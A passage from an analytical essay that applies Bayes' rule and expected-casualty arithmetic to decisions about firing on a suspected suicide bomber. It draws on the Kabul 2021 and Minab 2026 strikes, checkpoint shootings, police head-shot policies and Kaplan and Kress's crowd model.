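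| No reaction to a shouted warning | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Walking towards the crowd | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

If the three signs are independent, they multiply the odds that the man is a bomber by 50 × 3 × 1.5 = 225. A starting chance of one in a million rises to only about 1 in 4,400, while a starting chance of 1 in 100 rises to 69%.

A sign's rarity among harmless people matters more than how well it fits the popular idea of a bomber. A bomber would walk towards the stalls, but most shoppers do too, so this is barely evidence. If the man stops to chat with a stallholder who knows him, and harmless people do this more often than bombers, the likelihood ratio is below 1 and the odds that he is a bomber should fall.

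Some programs and checklists give points for each sign and add them up. This can give the same answer as Bayes' rule if the points are proportional to the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios. But a checklist that has points only for suspicious signs will overestimate the danger, because a harmless person will collect more points the longer someone watches him.

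### Signs that share a source

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent among bombers and also among harmless people. Among harmless men, the chance of ignoring a warning probably depends on whether the man is wearing a heavy coat. Those who wear heavy coats on warm days may be old or ill more often than other people, and so more likely not to hear or understand a shout. If 40% of them ignore warnings rather than 20%, while the figure for bombers in coats stays at 60%, ignoring the warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 once we know about the coat. With a prior of 1 in 100, the chance that the man is a bomber is then 53% rather than 69%.

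Intelligence reports can depend on each other much more strongly. Suppose that two informants each name the same man, that the prior probability that he is a bomber is 1 in 1,000, and that each report has a likelihood ratio of 30. If the informants learned about him separately, the two reports multiply the odds by 900, and the chance that he is a bomber is 47%. If both are repeating what the same person told them, the second report adds nothing, so the odds are multiplied by only 30 and the chance is 3%. An analyst who sees two reports from two agencies may not be able to tell whether they came from the same source.

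A video camera may take 25 pictures a second, but if a back brace looks like a bomb in one picture, it will probably look like one in the next hundred. Software that treated each picture as independent evidence would soon wrongly put the probability of a bomb close to 100%. If an analyst watches the same video and agrees with the software, his agreement adds evidence only to the extent that he tends to make different mistakes from the software.

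### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a bombing at the airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city because the people directing the strike believed the car was carrying another bomb. They were wrong, and the missile killed ten civilians.

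The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021) lists three of his children, aged 20, 16 and 10, and a cousin aged 30 among the other victims. Seven of the dead were children, and the youngest was two.

There are three main accounts of how this happened. The New York Times reconstructed Ahmadi's day in September 2021 from security-camera footage and interviews with his colleagues. In November 2021 Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, finished an investigation based on interviews with 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. His full report is classified, but a one-page summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), is public ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties). The third account is an earlier investigation by US Central Command, which runs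 American operations in the region. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), the military never completed that investigation, and the Times obtained 66 redacted pages of it through a lawsuit.

Before the strike, American intelligence had warned of an attack on the airport involving a white Corolla with explosives, and according to The Dallas Express, US personnel had been told to look out for such a car. White Corollas are common in Kabul. If there were 5,000 of them and the warning was right about one, a car that matched the description would have only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that one. Ahmadi's car drew attention partly because it stopped at a place that the military associated with the Islamic State. The New York Times found that his early stops were to pick up colleagues and his employer's laptop. The mistake was to conclude that a car that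 fit the warning was the car the warning described. The warning may have been right, since the newspaper also reported that militants fired rockets at the airport from a similar vehicle the next morning.

The Intercept (2021) criticised Said's account for suggesting that acts like picking up a laptop bag were enough to justify the strike. A bag could hold a bomb, but office workers carry laptops every day, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The analysts asked whether the bag was consistent with an attack, but they also needed to ask how often harmless people carry one.

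A strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions about the car over eight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The New York Times reported from the released pages that analysts took the driver's erratic route as a sign that he was trying to avoid surveillance. He was running errands and giving colleagues lifts, which also makes a route erratic. Each new stop looked suspicious because the analysts already suspected the driver, so the stops were not independent evidence against him.

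The analysts also thought that a package loaded into the car contained explosives. Their video didn't show what was inside, so they inferred this partly from the package's size and how carefully people handled it. The newspaper's September reconstruction included security-camera footage of Ahmadi and a colleague filling plastic containers with water at the office to take home. Full water containers are heavy, and people handle them carefully too.

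**The people nearby.** Said found that the strike cell was also wrong about who was in the target area. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but that nobody noticed the child at the time. The strike cell treated not having seen a child as evidence that there was none. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they had searched, and people watching a car may miss someone at the edge of the picture. This mistake concerned c, the expected deaths from the shot itself, and would have mattered even if Ahmadi had been a bomber.

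Officials at first claimed that the video showed secondary explosions, and that these indicated a "substantial amount of explosive material" in the car. The Intercept calls these claims false. By 17 September, officials were telling the New York Times that the cause was probably a propane or gas tank. A second explosion is some evidence of a bomb, but much weaker evidence if the missile hit a car in a yard where there may be fuel and cooking gas.

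The last mistake came after the missile had hit, and it made the strike look like a success. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, called the strike "righteous". ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle* recounts that the Pentagon maintained it had killed at least one Islamic State facilitator until 17 September, when it admitted that all the dead were civilians. ScheerPost's *Pentagon Doc Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed* (2023) quotes the New York Times' finding that some of the Pentagon's own analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, and within three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead.

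An army that counts a fireball as confirmation that the target was a bomber will record some false positives as correct judgments. It may then think its judgments are well calibrated when they are not. The Intercept notes that the many international journalists in Kabul made it easier to disprove the official story. A similar mistake in a remote valley might never have been discovered.

### Confirmation bias

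Said blamed the deaths on execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret unclear evidence as supporting it. In terms of Bayes' rule, it often means using the prior twice. Analysts should start with a higher probability because of an intelligence report, but they count the report twice if they also judge a package more suspicious because of it and then treat the package as further evidence that the report was correct.

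The error from even a slight bias of this kind grows as the analyst keeps watching, and can be large after eight hours. Suppose a driver does ten ambiguous things, each as likely for a harmless person as for a bomber. The likelihood ratio is 1 each time, so the odds that he is a bomber should not change. If the analyst instead treats each act as twice as likely for a bomber, the odds double ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024. A driver who started with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a bomber now seems about as likely as not to be one, although the analyst has learned nothing about him.

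Designers can build confirmation bias into software. A program might lower its threshold for detecting a "suspicious package" whenever it has marked someone as a suspect, and then raise that person's suspect score because it has detected one. The score could keep rising this way even if nobody involved was biased.

Said called the strike "an honest mistake", and Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that he also cited the heightened threat. His investigation found no violation of law. Human Rights Watch (2021) disputed this, and argued that press reporting on the strike was compelling evidence that the team had not taken all feasible precautions. The dispute is hard to settle because Said's full report and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) are both classified. The 25 minutes of video that UPI (2022)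 describes cover only the final minutes before the strike and its immediate aftermath, so outsiders cannot check what the analysts saw during most of the day.

Said also warned against generalising from this strike to other drone strikes, calling it "very unique" because time was short and the threat was high. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that Said's own account raises profound questions about the methods used throughout the drone programme. We cannot infer from a single strike how often those methods fail. But time pressure only partly explains the error, because the team watched the car for eight hours, far longer than anyone will watch the man in the market. Inferring what people are doing from where a vehicle stops and what they load into it isn't unique to that day either.

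Said's recommendations included procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike. Sharing information could reduce confirmation bias if it brings in someone with independent knowledge. One of Ahmadi's colleagues could have explained the containers, while more people watching the same video with the same warning in mind would have helped less. London police made a related mistake in 2005, when they followed Jean Charles de Menezes from a building linked to a suspected bomber and shot him at Stockwell station.

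### Outdated information at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. The main error was in a record that nobody had corrected.

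The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's investigation, relying on unnamed officials who took part in it. They said that American intelligence still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown new construction for almost a decade. Walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

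The record was presumably accurate once, but a prior becomes less reliable as the information behind it ages. If 5% of listed military sites changed their use each year, about 37% of the records would be wrong after nine years. A planner who sees "Revolutionary Guard facility" without a date cannot allow for this. The same problem arises in the market if the drone relies on a years-old file that describes the man as a militant.

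A target normally passes through several stages of review, which may involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Having more reviewers helps catch errors only if some of them look at different evidence. If they all start from the same outdated entry, their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have looked at the site afresh, but officials said that none of them reviewed it. Central Command had cut its team of these specialists from ten people to one. The officials were unsure whether such a review would have raised doubts.

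A United Nations fact-finding mission reached harsher conclusions in September 2026. It found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also said that American forces had relied on inadequately checked intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials in the Los Angeles Times instead described an outdated classification of the building. Both accounts could be true, but the public evidence does not show how they are connected.

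There is strong evidence that US missiles hit the school, but the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The officials said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent compound. In March, responding to a report of the military's preliminary findings, Human Rights Watch argued that the strike was more than a blameless mistake, because the law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions. The full Pentagon report has been almost complete for months, but according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials intended to withhold it until at least after the US elections.

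#### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll vary. The Iranian prosecutor's is the most detailed, with 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*, which also gives a figure of 168. A UN special rapporteur told the Human Rights Council that at least 175 people had died, according to a United Nations transcript. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The three children beyond the prosecutor's 120 may be pupils whose remains searchers never found.

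The UN mission's figures are compatible with the prosecutor's. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two American strikes that day, at Minab and the town of Lamerd. The mission reported 22 people killed or injured at Lamerd, so at least 156 people died at Minab if both figures cover the same events.

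These counts may not be independent, because most of the information about individual victims comes from Iranian authorities. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand, who doubted early official claims of 168 to 180 deaths because nobody outside the government had confirmed them. Her doubt was reasonable at the time, and the Iranian count later came down. She also asked why dozens of boys would be in a girls' school, but the school taught boys and girls on separate floors. A toll of about 156 now has the best support, but it does not come from an independent count of bodies.

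#### Whether AI played a part

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan operations. The site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said that staff had spent hours preparing target lists in past conflicts, and that Maven reduced much of this work to minutes. They also said that some personnel relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It is unclear why those personnel expected this.

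Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. The company has an interest in saying so, and the officials may have an interest in blaming the software, since that could deflect blame from the people who approved the target. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir had since added a function that rechecks intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and that the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Maven checked intelligence less thoroughly before, but it doesn't prove that the new checks would have flagged the school.

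The later Straits Times article also lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, but it cites a Bloomberg News investigation that appears to be the source of the Los Angeles Times story too, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. If the officials are right, AI contributed by speeding up the work and making people more likely to trust records that nobody had rechecked. No public evidence shows that an algorithm mistook the school for a military building. The site was already misclassified before it was entered into Maven, and the missiles did not select it as a target.

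### Shootings at checkpoints

Kabul and Minab are famous because they went badly, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such judgments are wrong. Checkpoints provide more cases. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan often had a few seconds to decide whether an approaching car was a bomb, and they sometimes fired at drivers who came too close or failed to stop.

In March 2010 the New York Times reported, citing military officials in Kabul, that American and NATO troops at checkpoints and in convoys had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 since the previous summer. None had turned out to be a danger to the troops. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces there, told his soldiers much the same. Also in 2010, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, analysed leaked American military logs from Iraq. It counted 832 deaths at checkpoints between 2004 and 2009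 and concluded that 681 of the dead, about four in five, were civilians.

Bayes' rule helps explain these results. A car bomber is unlikely to stop when soldiers signal to him, but a harmless driver may also fail to stop because he has not seen the signal, does not understand it or is frightened. Since almost all drivers are harmless, most of those who fail to stop will be harmless too, even if a bomber is much more likely to do so than a harmless driver. The same reasoning applies to the man who ignored the shout in the market.

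The Iraqi figures depend on soldiers' own reports, and soldiers who had just shot someone had a reason to record him as an insurgent, so the true share of civilians may be higher. However, a count of people shot leaves out bombers who reached a checkpoint and detonated their explosives, and people who decided not to attack because they might be shot. It can show how many of the people shot were harmless, but not how many attacks the shooting prevented.

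## Whether a shot would prevent the explosion

Suppose now that the man in the heavy coat really is a bomber and will detonate his bomb among the shoppers unless someone stops him. A shot could still fail to save them. The probability that it prevents the explosion is s, and it depends on four conditions:

- The shot hits him.
- It incapacitates him before he can act.
- Nothing else sets off the bomb, such as a switch that works when he lets go of it, a timer or a second person.
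- The impact of the shot does not set it off.

A shot that kills him may not meet the second condition, because he may still be able to move a hand for a while before he dies.

The probability s is the product of the probabilities of the four conditions, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. The figures in this table are invented.

| Condition | Probability | s if this condition were certain |
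|---|---|---|
| The shot hits | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| It incapacitates him in time | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Nothing else sets off the bomb | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| The impact does not set it off | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| **All four (s)** | **0.51** | |

The shot has about an even chance of preventing the explosion, even though two of the four conditions are almost certain to hold. The third condition matters most here, and the shooter cannot affect it. Improving the drone's aim until it hit 99% of the time would raise s, the probability that the shot prevents the explosion, only from 0.51 to 0.53.

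The third figure, 0.70, also differs from the others because it reflects how little anyone at the market knows about this particular bomb, which either has another trigger or does not. If the police learned that this group never uses other triggers, s would rise to 0.72. If they learned that it always does, s would be close to zero, and shooting the man might only make the bomb go off sooner.

That could still save lives, because a bomb that explodes 30 metres short of the stalls will probably kill fewer people than one that explodes among them. The value of s covers only prevented explosions, so it leaves out this benefit. Anyone using s to decide whether to fire should therefore also estimate how many people would be within range of the bomb if the shot failed to prevent the explosion.

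### How long a wounded man can move

The shooting of Usman Khan in November 2019 shows that the first two conditions can be hard to meet. Khan had killed two people with knives at Fishmongers' Hall in London, and he ran onto London Bridge wearing what looked like a suicide vest. According to BBC News' *Fishmongers' Hall*, six police officers fired 20 shots at him, 18 of them within 90 seconds. They had permission to take a "critical shot", which is meant to stop a suspect before he can set off a bomb.

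Twelve of the 20 bullets hit Usman Khan, and the Jersey Evening Post reports that only three caused fatal injuries. He bled to death from wounds to the chest and abdomen. The Independent's *Fishmongers’ Hall terrorist Usman Khan was shot 12 times by armed police* reports that he kept moving for eight minutes after the first two shots, and that officers fired again because they feared he would get up or detonate the device.

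The vest was a fake. If it had been real, Khan might have had time to set it off, although a man who is still moving can't necessarily work a trigger. One chaotic shooting is a poor basis for estimating how often police bullets hit, but it shows that several hits to the body may not incapacitate someone quickly. Police forces had tried to solve this problem by aiming at the head.

### Why police forces chose the head

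London's Metropolitan Police began to rethink its tactics after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and developed Operation Kratos, a set of plans for dealing with suspected suicide bombers. *Stockwell One* (2007), the Independent Police Complaints Commission's report on the shooting of Jean Charles de Menezes, gives the fullest public account of the reasoning behind the plans.

Police researchers who studied suicide attacks around the world found that most of the explosives used were extremely sensitive to impact, so a bullet in the chest might set off a bomb worn there. They also found that a bomber who realised the police had identified him was very likely to detonate at once. The IPCC cites the investigation of the 2004 Madrid bombings, during which suspects set off a device as police approached and a number of people died.

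The first conclusion is a reason to avoid shooting the man in the chest. The second is a reason not to shout a warning and to make sure he cannot move after the shot. Police chiefs drafted wording for the national firearms manual under which officers might give no warning, and "the shot may be to the head to avoid detonating an explosive device". The manual did not include this wording when the IPCC published its report. Tasers were not a solution because they too might set off the explosive, as the Metropolitan Police's *Operation Kratos* explains.

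Aiming at the head makes the second and fourth conditions easier to meet and the first harder, because the head is smaller than the chest. Suppose the figures in the table describe a shot at the chest. Aiming at the head might reduce the chance of a hit from 95% to 80%, but raise the chance of incapacitating the man in time from 80% to 98% and the chance that the impact does not set off the bomb from 95% to 99%. s would then rise from 0.51 to 0.54. An officer standing next to the man would hardly ever miss, and with a 99% chance of a hit, s would be 0.67. If the chance of hitting the head fell below about 74%, the chest would be the better target. These figures are also invented, but they suggest that a tactic designed for officers at close range may not suit a weapon firing from a moving aircraft.

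The Metropolitan Police objected to the phrase "shoot to kill policy". Kratos covered a range of tactics, starting with a stop by an unarmed officer, and the IPCC confirms that the police always preferred to arrest a suspect earlier. A lethal shot was for a bomber in a populated area whom nobody could control or disarm from a safe distance. The police also gave figures to show how rarely they came close to using lethal force. Between 21 July and 4 August 2005, the public made 763 calls about possible suicide bombers. Officers referred 11 of these to the senior officer who could authorise armed action, and sent armed police to a meeting point in six cases.

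On 22 July, officers shot de Menezes in the head at Stockwell station, killing him. He had no bomb and no connection with terrorism. Neither the commanders nor the two officers who fired claimed that the shooting was a formal Kratos decision, and the IPCC found that the operation did not precisely fit the existing plans. Barbara Wilding, who had led the group that wrote the policy, later admitted that it had not prepared for an intelligence-gathering operation turning into a live and mobile threat, according to OODA Loop (2006). The chief officers' association still defended the policy that year, the Associated Press reported in *British police back shoot to kill policy, despite killing of innocent man*.

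The association could reasonably argue that a mistaken identification does not refute the reasoning about where to aim, which assumes that the man is a bomber. But the tactic makes the consequences of a mistake worse. A harmless man has some chance of surviving a bullet in the body and almost none of surviving several in the head. If officers give no warning, he also loses the chance to stop, raise his hands and show them that they are wrong.

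#### The American guidelines

The International Association of Chiefs of Police, a US-based group that had about 20,000 members, published similar advice on 8 July 2005, the day after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. It told officers who needed to use lethal force against a suspected bomber to "aim for the head" (Horwitz, 2005, *Police Chiefs Group Bolsters Policy on Suicide Bombers*). It also advised them to fire from cover in case the bomb exploded (Police1, *Suicide Bombers*), so it did not assume that a head shot would always prevent the explosion.

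The association went further on when to shoot. American officers had traditionally learned to use lethal force only against an imminent threat. Under the new guidelines they needed only a "reasonable basis" to believe that the suspect could detonate a bomb. An officer could therefore act on the chance that a man had a bomb without considering how likely he was to set it off, though p includes both.

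The American guidelines also listed signs that someone might be a bomber, including a heavy coat in warm weather, sweating, avoiding eye contact, mumbling prayers and pacing. Many harmless people do these things, so the signs are probably only modest evidence that someone is a bomber. The Metropolitan Police gave its officers no such profile, because its research had found that no single profile fitted suicide bombers and that relying on one could put the public at risk.

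American police forces did not have to follow this advice, since each of the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies sets its own rules. Terrance Gainer, the chief of the US Capitol Police, had retrained his officers the year before, after a trip to Israel. His narrower rule applied to a suspected bomber who refused to stop and be searched. Horwitz describes Israel as having a national policy of shooting suspected bombers in the head, and John Stevens, a former head of the Metropolitan Police, said the British instructions were the same. But RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, cites a report that the Israeli authorities denied ever issuing such guidelines.

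### What changes when a drone fires

Many armed drones carry a missile or an explosive charge rather than a gun. An explosion can incapacitate a man without a direct hit, so it makes the first two conditions easier to meet. But it exposes the bomb to heat, pressure and fragments, which makes the fourth condition harder to meet. If the chance of a hit were 98%, the chance of incapacitating him in time 95%, and the chance of not setting off the bomb 50%, s would be 0.33, well below the 0.51 for a bullet in the first example.

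A missile also raises c, the expected number of bystander deaths from the shot itself. In Kabul, where there was no bomb, a single missile killed ten people. Bullets can hit bystanders too. In October 2025 Jihad Al-Shamie attacked a synagogue in Manchester with a car and a knife while wearing a fake suicide belt. The Independent's *Manchester synagogue attack victim died after ‘being shot by armed police’* reports that officers shot him dead, and that a police bullet killed Adrian Daulby, a worshipper who was holding the doors shut from inside. The Independent's *No evidence of police misconduct in Manchester synagogue attack response* reports that police gunfire also wounded a second man, and that the police watchdog found no sign of misconduct in the first days of its investigation. Henrys (2026), *Home Secretary announces public inquiry into Manchester Synagogue terror attack deaths*,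 reports that a public inquiry will examine the deaths.

A drone with a loudspeaker could play a recorded warning, but it could not arrest the man or look under his coat. The Kratos plans treated a lethal shot as the last of several options, while a drone armed only with a missile can otherwise only keep watching and call for help.

One clear advantage of using a drone is that no officer has to stand near the bomb. The IPCC included the police among the third parties whose safety it discussed. An officer a few metres from a suspect may fire early partly to save his own life, while a drone's operators can wait for better evidence without risking theirs. Designers would waste this advantage if they set the drone to fire as early as a frightened officer would.

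### Kaplan and Kress's model of a crowd

Shooting the bomber is only one way to reduce casualties. Kaplan and Kress (2005), in *Operational effectiveness of suicide-bomber-detector schemes*, compared it with telling the crowd to run away or drop to the ground. They asked how many casualties a city could avoid if its detectors never missed a bomber within 10 metres and never raised a false alarm.

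Their model estimates how many people a bomb would hit if nobody intervened, how much each response would reduce that number given at least ten seconds' warning, and how often the detectors would give that much warning. Multiplying the reduction in casualties by the probability of a timely warning gives the average number of casualties avoided per attack.

#### How bodies shield each other

In the standard version, 100 people stand at random positions in a circle with a radius of 10 metres. Each is modelled as a cylinder 1.75 metres tall and half a metre wide. The bomber walks to the centre and detonates, and fragments fly out in all directions. Kaplan and Kress assumed that a fragment never passes through one person to hit another, so anyone standing behind someone else is safe.

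The probability that a person has nobody between him and the bomber is:

exposure = e^(−d × w × x)

Here d is the number of people per square metre, w is a person's width in metres and x is the distance from the bomber in metres. With 100 people in the circle, d is about 0.32, so someone 5 metres away has a 45% chance of being exposed, and someone 10 metres away has a 20% chance. With 200 people, these chances fall to 20% and 4%. Adding people to the circle therefore puts more of them at risk but also gives each of them more protection. In a very dense crowd, the extra protection outweighs the increase in the number of people at risk, so the expected number of casualties falls as the crowd grows.

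The bomb in the standard version hits 28.5 people on average. In Israel, 85 suicide bombings between 2001 and 2003 killed 471 civilians and wounded 3,390, an average of about 5.5 killed and 40 wounded per attack. Kaplan and Kress considered their lower figure reasonable because their model leaves out injuries from flying glass and falling debris. N counts only deaths, so 28.5 is not an estimate of it. The Israeli average would put N at 5 or 6.

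#### Shooting, running and dropping to the ground

For a wide range of crowds and bombs, preventing the explosion would spare 10 to 35 people. If an attempt to stop the bomber had a 50% chance of success, the expected number spared would fall to between 5 and 18. The 50% is close to the value of s in the first table, but both figures are illustrative, so neither is evidence for the other. Kaplan and Kress also assumed that a failed attempt would have no effect, which leaves out stray bullets and bombs that go off early.

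In Kaplan and Kress's model, if everyone managed to lie on their side before the standard bomb exploded, the expected number of casualties fell from 28.5 to 8.8. A shot with a 50% chance of success would only halve it, to about 14. A warning to drop also does far less harm than a bullet if the man turns out to be innocent. But it might prompt a real bomber to detonate before anyone has dropped, a risk the model did not include.

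The same advice raised expected casualties from 37.3 to 50 when the bomb had far more fragments. People lying down present a smaller target, but they no longer shield those behind them, and a bomb with enough fragments is likely to hit even a small target.

Running away can fail for a similar reason. If half of the 100 people left the circle before a very large bomb exploded, expected casualties would fall from about 37 to 30. But if half of 300 people left, expected casualties would rise from about 25 to 36 under Kaplan and Kress's formula, because the 150 who remained would have lost much of the protection the crowd gave them.

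These increases depend on the assumption that bodies stop every fragment. If bodies stopped none, running away or dropping to the ground could only help. Bodies presumably stop some fragments but not all, so although the model only weakly supports telling a crowd nothing, it is a good reason to think carefully about what to tell them.

#### Whether a warning would come in time

Kaplan and Kress placed their detectors in two imaginary cities. In the first, the bomber walks along a grid of streets and chooses a shop, and a detector at every junction always gives enough warning. In the second, he arrives at a random point in a large open plaza and walks straight to the nearest crowd. Even if the detectors cover all his possible routes, he may pass one less than ten seconds before he reaches the crowd. When bombers take 60 seconds on average to reach the crowd, 86% of the warnings come in time,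 and when they take 30 seconds, 76% do.

If everyone dropped to the ground, perfect detectors with full coverage would spare 19.7 people per attack in the streets and 16.9 in the plaza. With half the coverage, they would spare 9.9 and 8.5. If half the crowd fled from a very large bomb instead, full coverage would spare only 7.3 people in the streets and 6.3 in the plaza. A city would need about 150 perfect detectors to detect 80% of bombers in time in a plaza 500 metres square.

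Kaplan and Kress concluded that such schemes would not reliably protect the public from attacks at random places, though detectors could be very useful at the entrances to known targets. They rejected the argument that detectors would deter bombers, because suicide bombers had often attacked openly defended places. Their conclusion is persuasive for real detectors, which miss bombs and raise false alarms, but it is less clear that their numbers support it "decisively", as they claim. In the standard version, more than half of all casualties in either city would be avoided if coverage were full and the crowd dropped to the ground. The main objections to the schemes are that they would need a lot of equipment and that the responses work badly against larger bombs.

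The model also gives a rough estimate of how much a fast autonomous weapon could help. Suppose that a drone could respond instantly, while police officers needed the full ten seconds. With full coverage of the plaza and an average walk of 60 seconds, the drone would have time to try to stop every bomber, compared with 86% for the police. If half of the attempts succeeded, the drone's speed would prevent 7 more explosions in every 100 attacks. The gain would be larger where bombers appeared closer to the crowd, as in the market. It would be smaller if the drone's software, unlike the perfect detectors, sometimes needed a second scan.

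### Why s is hard to learn

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the shot. If the shot hits and no bomb explodes, it may have prevented an explosion, or there may have been none to prevent. The four men who attacked London's transport system on 21 July 2005 carried devices that police experts considered viable, yet none exploded as intended, and at first investigators could not explain why. If an officer had shot one of the men a second before he tried to detonate his bomb, almost everyone would have credited the officer with saving the passengers. Khan and Al-Shamie wore fake devices, so the fact that nothing exploded after police shot them is not evidence about s either.

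Counting such cases as successes makes s look too high. Suppose that police shoot ten men who have real bombs, and seven of the bombs do not explode, an apparent success rate of 70%. If four of those seven would not have exploded anyway, because the bomb was faulty or the man would have changed his mind, the shots prevented only three of the six explosions that would otherwise have happened, and s is 50%. Investigators could identify the faulty bombs afterwards, but not the men who would have changed their minds.

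If a bomb explodes just after a shot, witnesses may not be able to tell whether the bullet set it off, the bomber set it off, or the bomber had already begun to detonate it when the officer fired. After a missile strike, it may be unclear whether there was a bomb at all, as with the supposed secondary explosion in Kabul.

Even if investigators knew whether each shot had prevented an explosion, s would be uncertain because there would be few cases. If five of ten shots had prevented an explosion, the true value of s could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The ten cases would also involve different bombs, weapons and distances, so their average might not apply to the next case.

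Records of interrupted attacks could add to the evidence, but most concern a much earlier stage. Kaplan and Kress report that Israel stopped the great majority of planned suicide attacks by arresting would-be bombers or destroying bomb-making laboratories, and they recommend investing in intelligence for this reason. An arrest days before an attack avoids all four conditions in the table, which is a strong argument for arresting early. But the arrests can't be used to estimate the chance that a shot in the last few seconds would work, and some of the plotters might never have carried out their plans.

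Researchers have the same difficulty with other measures against terrorism. *On Evidence-Based Practice in Disaster Risk Reduction* says that hardly anyone tries to evaluate them, and that the evidence is "secret, elusive, or perhaps merely lacking". *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* is a plan for a survey of research on protecting crowded places, and one of its main aims is to find out how much good evidence there is.

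Simulations cannot fill this gap because they need a value for s as an input. Kaplan and Kress's model can estimate how many casualties a 50% chance of stopping the bomber would avoid, but not whether the chance is 50%. Later work has mostly changed other parts of the problem. *Optimal placement of suicide bomber detectors*, from the State University of New York at Buffalo, extends their model to an area where the possible targets are known, to work out where detectors should go. It keeps the assumption that people stand at random positions. If real crowds cluster around stalls and entrances, both models could be wrong in the same way, so agreement between them would not show that either is right.

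Studying the four conditions separately is more promising. Engineers can measure on a firing range how often a weapon hits a moving target. Doctors know something about how quickly different wounds incapacitate people, and bomb disposal experts can test how recovered explosives react to an impact. For the third condition, the police would have to know how a particular group builds its bombs, and they have nothing to examine if the group has never attacked before.

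## Calculating whether to fire, look again or hold fire

The quantities p, s, N and c are enough for a simple rule. Under this rule, the drone fires at the man in the heavy coat if fewer innocent people would die on average than if it held fire.

If the drone holds fire, the man detonates a bomb with probability p and kills N bystanders, so the expected number of deaths is p × N. If it fires, the expected number has three parts:

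- p × (1 − s) × N, for an explosion that the shot fails to prevent
- 1 − p, for the chance that the man is harmless and the shot kills him
- c, for bystanders killed by the shot itself

Firing therefore lowers the expected number of innocent deaths when

p × s × N > (1 − p) + c

The left side is the number of lives the shot saves on average, and the right side is the number it takes. Solving for p gives the threshold above which firing saves more lives than it costs:

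p > (1 + c) ÷ (1 + s × N)

Suppose that N is 20 and c is 0.5. If s is 0.5, the threshold is 1.5 ÷ 11, or about 14%, so 86% of the people shot at exactly this threshold would be harmless. To see how the rule can allow this, imagine 220 such people. Thirty of them are about to detonate a bomb, and shooting them prevents 15 explosions and saves 300 lives. The shots also kill 190 harmless people and 110 bystanders, which makes 300 deaths. (A few of the 190 may have carried a bomb that they would not have set off. The rule counts them as innocent.)

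The threshold rises quickly as s falls. It reaches 50% when s is 0.1. When s is 0.025, no p below certainty justifies firing, because even a shot at a definite bomber would, on average, save half a life and take half a life.

Twenty is a high value for N, well above the Israeli average of 5.5 that Kaplan and Kress cite. *Violent Deaths of Iraqi Civilians, 2003–2008* gives 19 deaths per bombing for suicide bombers of unknown affiliation who attacked civilians. For bombers from groups fighting the US-led coalition, it gives 11 if they were on foot and 7 if in vehicles. These Iraqi averages include only bombings that killed at least one civilian, so they overestimate the deaths to expect from the next bomb. The table shows the threshold for p with c still at 0.5.

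| | N = 5.5 | N = 11 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s = 0.5** | 40% | 23% | 14% |
| **s = 0.1** | 97% | 71% | 50% |
| **s = 0.025** | Never fire | Never fire | Never fire |

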